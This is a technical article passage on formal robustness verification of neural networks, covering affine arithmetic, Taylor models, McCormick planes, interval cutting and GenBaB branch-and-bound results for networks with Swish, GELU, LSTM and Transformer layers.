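In 2020, Shi and colleagues verified Transformers with up to three layers and 256 numbers per word, and considered pre-trained models such as BERT too difficult to bound tightly. Huang and colleagues used networks of the same depth and width, which they attribute to the limits of current methods and their hardware. Liu and colleagues tested networks with up to six layers and 512 numbers per word, and also verified TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT with four layers and 312 numbers per word. In these main experiments, the perturbation affects one word of a short text.

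Computing time limits the size of the models that can be verified, partly because attention connects every word to every other. In the 2020 experiments, back-substitution through all layers took about 140 seconds on a reduced Yelp model. Carrying the linear bounds forward through the attention layers and using back-substitution elsewhere took about 25 seconds, and the certified perturbation was almost as large.

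A verifier can usually certify even a deep network for some extremely small perturbation, so the number of layers does not show whether the bounds are useful. Shi and colleagues therefore compared the certified distance with the distance to the nearest replacement word that changes the prediction. The true limit lies between the two. On Yelp, with Euclidean distance, the certified distance averaged 48 per cent of the distance to that word for one layer, 14 per cent for two and 7 per cent for three. On the film reviews, the figures were 69, 50 and 29 per cent. For the three-layer Yelp network, plain interval propagation certified a distance about a hundred million times smaller than the linear bounds did.

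All three groups used networks with ReLU feed-forward layers. Their results therefore include the tightness lost by splitting attention, but not the tightness lost by splitting GELU or SwiGLU in the same network.

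## Can the lost connection be recovered while still splitting the function?

A verifier that splits Swish into a sigmoid and a multiplication can still take into account that both factors depend on x. It can carry x through the multiplication as a symbol, or choose planes for the product that suit the rest of the network. It can also divide the interval of x into shorter ones, because neither factor varies much on a short interval.

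### Affine arithmetic

Affine arithmetic replaces each interval by a formula. A quantity x in [0, 1] becomes 0.5 + 0.5e, where the symbol e stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1. Both occurrences of x in x − x contain the same e, so the difference is

(0.5 + 0.5e) − (0.5 + 0.5e) = 0.

For Swish on [−1.5, 5.5], x is 2 + 3.5e. The sigmoid is not linear, so the program encloses it between two parallel lines, the chord 0.1162x + 0.3567 and the tangent with the same slope, 0.1162x + 0.6491. A new symbol d, also between −1 and 1, records where the sigmoid lies between them:

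s = 0.7354 + 0.4067e + 0.1462d.

Multiplying this by x gives

x·s = 1.4707 + 3.3873e + 0.2924d + 1.4236e² + 0.5117ed.

The last two terms are quadratic, so an affine form cannot contain them. The standard rule replaces both with a single new symbol whose coefficient is 3.5 · (0.4067 + 0.1462) = 1.9353. The resulting range for Swish is [−4.14, 7.09], wider than the [−1.49, 5.48] from plain interval arithmetic. At the midpoint of the interval, x = 2, the lower line is at −0.76, compared with −0.25 for the better McCormick plane.

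The standard rule is so loose here because it allows e² to be negative. Using e² ≥ 0 raises the lower line at x = 2 to 0.67, which no mixture of the two McCormick planes can match. The program can do better still by keeping the square until it has dealt with d. For positive x, the smallest product comes from the smallest sigmoid, so

x·s ≥ x(0.1162x + 0.3567) = 0.1162x² + 0.3567x.

The right-hand side is convex, and its tangent at x = 2 is 0.8216x − 0.4649. For negative x, this line also stays below the product of x and the sigmoid's upper line, so it is sound on the whole interval. At x = 2 the line is at 1.18 and Swish is at 1.76. The difference of 0.58 is x times the error of the sigmoid's chord, so the box loss is gone and only the nesting loss remains. The area between the line and the chord of Swish is 10.0, compared with 19.9 for the better McCormick plane and 5.9 for the best whole-function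 line.

Back-substitution cannot carry an x² term to earlier layers, so the verifier would have to form the square and bound it at the multiplication. This amounts to a special rule for products of x and a function of x, and the same rule would work for Swish, GELU, Mish and LiSHT.

### The same idea as geometry

Several affine forms that share symbols describe a zonotope, a shape whose opposite sides are parallel. For x and s above, it is a parallelogram around the sigmoid curve, with vertical sides at x = −1.5 and x = 5.5. Its area is 36 per cent of that of the box over which the McCormick planes must hold, and it excludes the box's upper left corner. The smallest product of x and s is −0.71 on the parallelogram, compared with −1.49 on the box. The parallelogram also includes values of s up to 1.29, although the sigmoid is always below 1, so a well-designed program intersects it with the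 box.

Affine forms also preserve dependence between approximation errors. The forward mode of linear bound propagation bounds the sigmoid s with separate lower and upper lines, so with the two parallel lines above, the range it gives for s − s is [−0.29, 0.29]. In affine arithmetic, both copies of s contain the same error term d, so the difference is 0. Back-substitution also gives 0, because the coefficients of s cancel.

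The drawback is that every nonlinear step adds a symbol, so a network with thousands of neurons produces forms with thousands of terms. The program can merge some symbols to shorten the forms, but this discards the dependence those symbols recorded.

### Taylor models and other curved bounds

A Taylor model keeps the quadratic term, and higher powers if desired. It represents a quantity as a polynomial in the inputs plus an interval for the remaining error. Products of polynomials are polynomials, so x · s keeps its x² term exactly, and only terms above the chosen degree go into the error interval.

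The method works well on short intervals. On [1.5, 2.5], the usual remainder formula bounds the error of the sigmoid's first-degree Taylor polynomial by 0.012 and that of its second-degree one by 0.0026. On [−1.5, 5.5], the second-degree bound is larger, at 0.89 compared with 0.59 for the first degree, although the second-degree polynomial's actual error never exceeds 0.24. Swish multiplies the sigmoid by x, which can be as large as 5.5, so the bound of 0.89 becomes 4.9, nearly the largest value of Swish on the interval.

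*Relaxation via Separable Estimators* (Zha, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) lists such overly conservative remainders among the drawbacks of Taylor models and of Chebyshev models, which use a different polynomial approximation. Another drawback is that the polynomial is generally not convex, so a solver has to relax it again before minimizing it. The amount of computation also grows steeply with the number of inputs. A linear expression in the 784 pixels of an MNIST image has 785 coefficients, a quadratic one has 308,505, and a cubic one has about 81 million.

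Their own method avoids the explosion by using only sums of one-variable functions. The sum can bend with each input but contains no cross terms, so the cost is essentially linear in the number of inputs. Its exact range is also easy to compute, by adding up the minima and maxima of the separate functions. For a function of one variable the bound can be the function itself, without any loss. Losses appear when inputs mix. For example, with x₁ and x₂ in [0, 1], their rules give

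x₁² + x₂² ≤ (x₁ + x₂)² ≤ 2x₁² + 2x₂².

The range, [0, 4], is exact, but at x₁ = x₂ = 1 the lower function is 2, while the true value is 4. In numerical case studies that included neural networks, Zha and colleagues found these bounds consistently tighter than McCormick's but slower to compute. They leave open whether the extra tightness is worth the time in a global optimizer.

Another approach keeps the McCormick rules but narrows the intervals they use. *Tighter McCormick Relaxations through Subgradient Propagation* (2017) does this for each intermediate result, using the slopes of the bounds computed so far. On a test function that multiplies two expressions in the same variable, this tightened the bounds significantly, even when the starting ranges came from Taylor forms. The method could help with the tanh form of GELU, where the range computed for x³ is too wide, but it would not help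 with a single Swish, where the ranges of x and of the sigmoid are already exact.

### Better planes for the product

A solver that accepts several inequalities at once can use all four McCormick planes for a product. Back-substitution cannot, so verifiers tune a weighted average instead. Huang and colleagues also tried planes derived from a curved bound. Let m_x and m_y be the midpoints of the two intervals and r_x and r_y half their widths. Then

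xy + (r_y/2r_x)(x − m_x)² + (r_x/2r_y)(y − m_y)² − r_x·r_y

is a convex function that never exceeds xy on the box, and each of its tangent planes is a sound lower bound. The verifier tunes the point of contact. On average over the box, the curved bound lies ⅔ · r_x·r_y below the product, while a McCormick plane lies r_x·r_y below it.

The curved bound should be compared with both McCormick planes together, even though it looks better than either one alone by this measure. The pointwise maximum of the two planes lies only ⅓ · r_x·r_y below the product on average. It is also the product's lower convex envelope, so no convex lower bound is higher at any point. A standard minimax argument then shows that for every sound lower plane, some weighted average of the two McCormick planes is at least as high throughout the box. Tangent planes therefore cannot improve on a well-tuned average.

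The experimental results are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues certified Transformers with one to three layers on two data sets, measuring the perturbation in three ways. In all 18 combinations, the average certified perturbation was larger with weighted planes than with tangent planes. On the one-layer networks for film reviews, the tangent planes did worse than the fixed plane of the 2020 method.

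α,β-CROWN uses the weighted average that Shi and colleagues introduced, and tunes its weights along with the slopes of the activation functions. Users do not pick a plane themselves: auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* lists five choices for the lower line of ReLU and none for products. In its optimized mode, the library by default tunes only the bounds of the last layer and leaves the intermediate intervals fixed. The weights then choose the best plane for a given box, but the box stays as wide as the first pass made it.

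This may be one reason tuning recovered less than a third of the MNIST images that splitting Swish had lost in the tests by Kern and colleagues.

### Cutting the interval

Cutting the input interval into parts makes the box on each part smaller. For Swish on [−1.5, 5.5], interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −1.494. After a cut at 0, the sigmoid lies in [0.182, 0.5] on the left part, so the lower bound there is −1.5 · 0.5 = −0.75. On the right part it is 0. A further cut at −0.75 divides the left part in two, with lower bounds of −1.5 · 0.321 = −0.481 and −0.75 · 0.5 = −0.375, so the overall lower bound is −0.481.

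The table shows further steps of the process. It also gives the bound obtained by replacing the sigmoid with lines and taking a well-tuned average of the McCormick planes. The true minimum is −0.278.

| Parts | Lower bound, intervals | Lower bound, planes |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | −1.494 | −0.633 |
| Cut at 0 | −0.750 | −0.375 |
| [−1.5, 0] in two equal parts | −0.481 | −0.309 |
| [−1.5, 0] in four equal parts | −0.368 | −0.286 |
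| [−1.5, 0] in eight equal parts | −0.322 | −0.280 |

Over the last three rows, the excess of the interval bound roughly halves each time, from 0.203 to 0.089 to 0.043, while the excess of the planes falls to roughly a quarter each time, from 0.031 to 0.008 to 0.002. These are the linear and quadratic rates already seen for Swish on narrow intervals, and they are typical of smooth functions. On an interval of width w, the gap of a McCormick relaxation is at most a constant times w², which *Convex Relaxations for Global Optimization Under Uncertainty Described by Continuous Random Variables* (2017) calls second-order pointwise convergence. Zha and colleagues add that this holds under mild regularity conditions.

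The difference matters most near a minimum. A solver can discard a small box only if the function has risen above the minimum by more than the excess of the bound. Near a smooth minimum, the function rises with the square of the distance. If the excess is proportional to w, boxes up to a distance of about √w remain, and in n dimensions their number grows like w^(−n/2) as the boxes shrink. If the excess is proportional to w², the number need not grow, but it can still be large if the constant is large. Zha and colleagues call this accumulation of small boxes the cluster problem and warn that McCormick relaxations can suffer from it when a formula has many intermediate factors. So the solver can still take a long time even when splitting preserves the w² rate.

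### How GenBaB chooses its cuts

In control problems, which have few inputs, a verifier can cut the input region directly into parts. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of these parts at once on a graphics processor. For images, cutting the intervals of neurons is more practical.

GenBaB, which Shi and colleagues built into α,β-CROWN, can cut the range of any quantity that feeds a nonlinear step, including the factors of a product. Each cut replaces one problem with two. In the subproblem where a neuron's input z is at most p, the verifier recomputes the bounding lines for the functions that use z. It may also add β(z − p) to the lower bound, for any β ≥ 0, because this term is never positive there. The added term can cancel other terms that depend on the same inputs, so the verifier tunes β too. It discards every subproblem whose lower bound is positive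 and cuts the others again, until none remain or time runs out.

In a split Swish, x feeds both the sigmoid and the multiplication, so one cut improves two relaxations. But to save time, GenBaB updates the stored intervals only for the neuron it cuts. If the program applies this rule literally, the multiplication still uses the old sigmoid interval, [0.182, 0.996], after a cut at x = 0. The planes on the left part then give a bound of −0.419 instead of −0.375.

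ReLU has one natural cutting point, zero. For other functions, GenBaB computes good points in advance. It goes through intervals within [−5, 5] in small steps and, for each one, looks for the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two parts. For sine on [−2, 3], this point is 1.52 instead of the midpoint, 0.5. If several functions use the same quantity, GenBaB adds up their areas. It stores these points in a table, which took one to two minutes to compute for networks with ordinary activation functions and about twelve minutes for LSTMs and vision Transformers. During verification, it looks up the point for the nearest interval.

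GenBaB must also decide which neuron to cut. Computing the true new bound for every candidate would take too long, so it estimates the bound. For each candidate, it recomputes the lines bounding the functions that take that neuron as input, then passes the output's linear bound back through those functions only. This leaves a linear expression in the neurons of one layer. GenBaB stored linear bounds on these neurons in terms of the network's inputs during the first pass, so it can substitute them directly and skip the layers in between. The candidate's score is the minimum of the resulting expression over the input region. An older rule for ReLU networks stops before this substitution and ignores the remaining linear terms.

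On a sine network with four layers of 100 neurons, branching with a generalized version of the older rule and splitting each interval at its midpoint verified 9 of 100 images. Using the new scores raised this to 56, and adding the precomputed points raised it to 60.

### What branching added

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB mainly on CIFAR-10 images with ε = 1/255 and a 300-second limit. They first removed the images that plain CROWN could certify and those for which an attack found a counterexample, so the counts cover only hard cases. The LSTM for MNIST comes from an earlier benchmark with ε = 0.01. Tuning is on in every column of the table, and the last column gives the number of cases for which the attack found no counterexample.

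| Network | Without branching | Cutting ReLU only | GenBaB | Open cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine, 4 × 100 | 4 | – | 60 | 100 |
| GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | – | 82 | 100 |
| GELU, 4 × 200 | 33 | – | 65 | 100 |
| GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | – | 39 | 100 |
| LSTM, MNIST | 82 | – | 84 | 98 |
| LSTM, 32 units | 16 | – | 20 | 100 |
| LSTM, 64 units | 9 | – | 14 | 100 |
| Vision Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
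| Vision Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| Vision Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Vision Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

The rise from 4 to 60 on the sine network is the most striking result, but it is not evidence that branching repairs a split function, because the verifier has its own rule for sine. Shi and colleagues also bound GELU as a whole. On these networks, the cuts reduce the error of replacing a curve with two straight lines, an error that occurs even when the function is not split.

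The LSTMs and vision Transformers do contain split functions. The verifier breaks the LSTM gates into sigmoid, tanh and a product, and the Transformers contain products, quotients, squares, roots and exponentials. Branching proved 2 to 5 more cases on the LSTMs and 48 to 69 more on the Transformers, but nearly all of the Transformer gains came from cutting ReLU neurons. Cutting the other operations as well added only one or two per network. The table doesn't show whether something other than the split operations prevented most of the proofs, or whether cutting those operations brought too little improvement within the time limit.

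### Can branching make up for a loose start?

At a single neuron, a verifier can recover the lost connection while still splitting the function. If it cuts [−1.5, 5.5] at x = 1 and updates both intervals, the total area between the lines for the split Swish falls from 19.9 to 4.8, which is less than the 5.9 between the whole-function lines without a cut. But a verifier with a whole-function rule can make the same cut, which reduces its area to 1.1. By this measure, a verifier that splits the function needs about one extra cut per neuron to match one that doesn't.

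If a proof needs one more cut at each of 20 neurons, and every cut applies to all existing subproblems, the number of subproblems grows by a factor of up to 2²⁰, or about a million. The actual number may be far smaller, because the verifier cuts the most promising neurons first, discards many subproblems early, and doesn't have to cut neurons that hardly affect the output. Still, the MNIST networks on which Paulsen and Wang compared the two approaches have 2,608 neurons, and splitting loosens the lines for most of these neurons before the first cut.

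Shi and colleagues found that branching proved no additional cases on two MNIST networks. On a sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons, the verifier proved 62 of the 92 cases the attack left open, both with and without branching. On a tanh network with six layers, it proved 65 of 94 both times. They explain that the initial bounds in the unproved cases were typically too loose, possibly because these networks had not been trained for robustness. Sigmoid and tanh have their own bounding rules, so splitting did not cause this looseness, but looseness from splitting should hinder branching in the same way. Branching also helped less on larger GELU networks, where it verified 38 more images at 100 neurons per layer, 32 more at 200 and 12 more at 500.

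The objection would be weaker if branching were faster. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues use linear constraints to shrink the regions that α,β-CROWN still has to examine. If a cut requires z ≤ p and a stored lower line for z exceeds p at some inputs, the verifier can drop those inputs. The smaller region also narrows the intervals of other neurons, including ones the verifier has not cut. On some problems, this clipping removed 96 per cent of the subproblems.

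Shi and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison between a better bound and more branching. They ran α,β-CROWN on the three attention networks on which Wei and colleagues had tested their softmax bounds, with the same 500 MNIST images and a perturbation of 0.02.

| Network | Tighter softmax bounds | α,β-CROWN, no branching | GenBaB | Open cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
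| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Large | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

On the small and medium networks, tuning alone beat the tighter softmax bounds, and with branching the verifier proved at least 95 per cent of the open cases. On the large network, the tighter bounds certified 30 more images than the tuned verifier did without branching. With branching, the verifier certified more images than the tighter bounds did, but it still left more than half of the open cases unproved.
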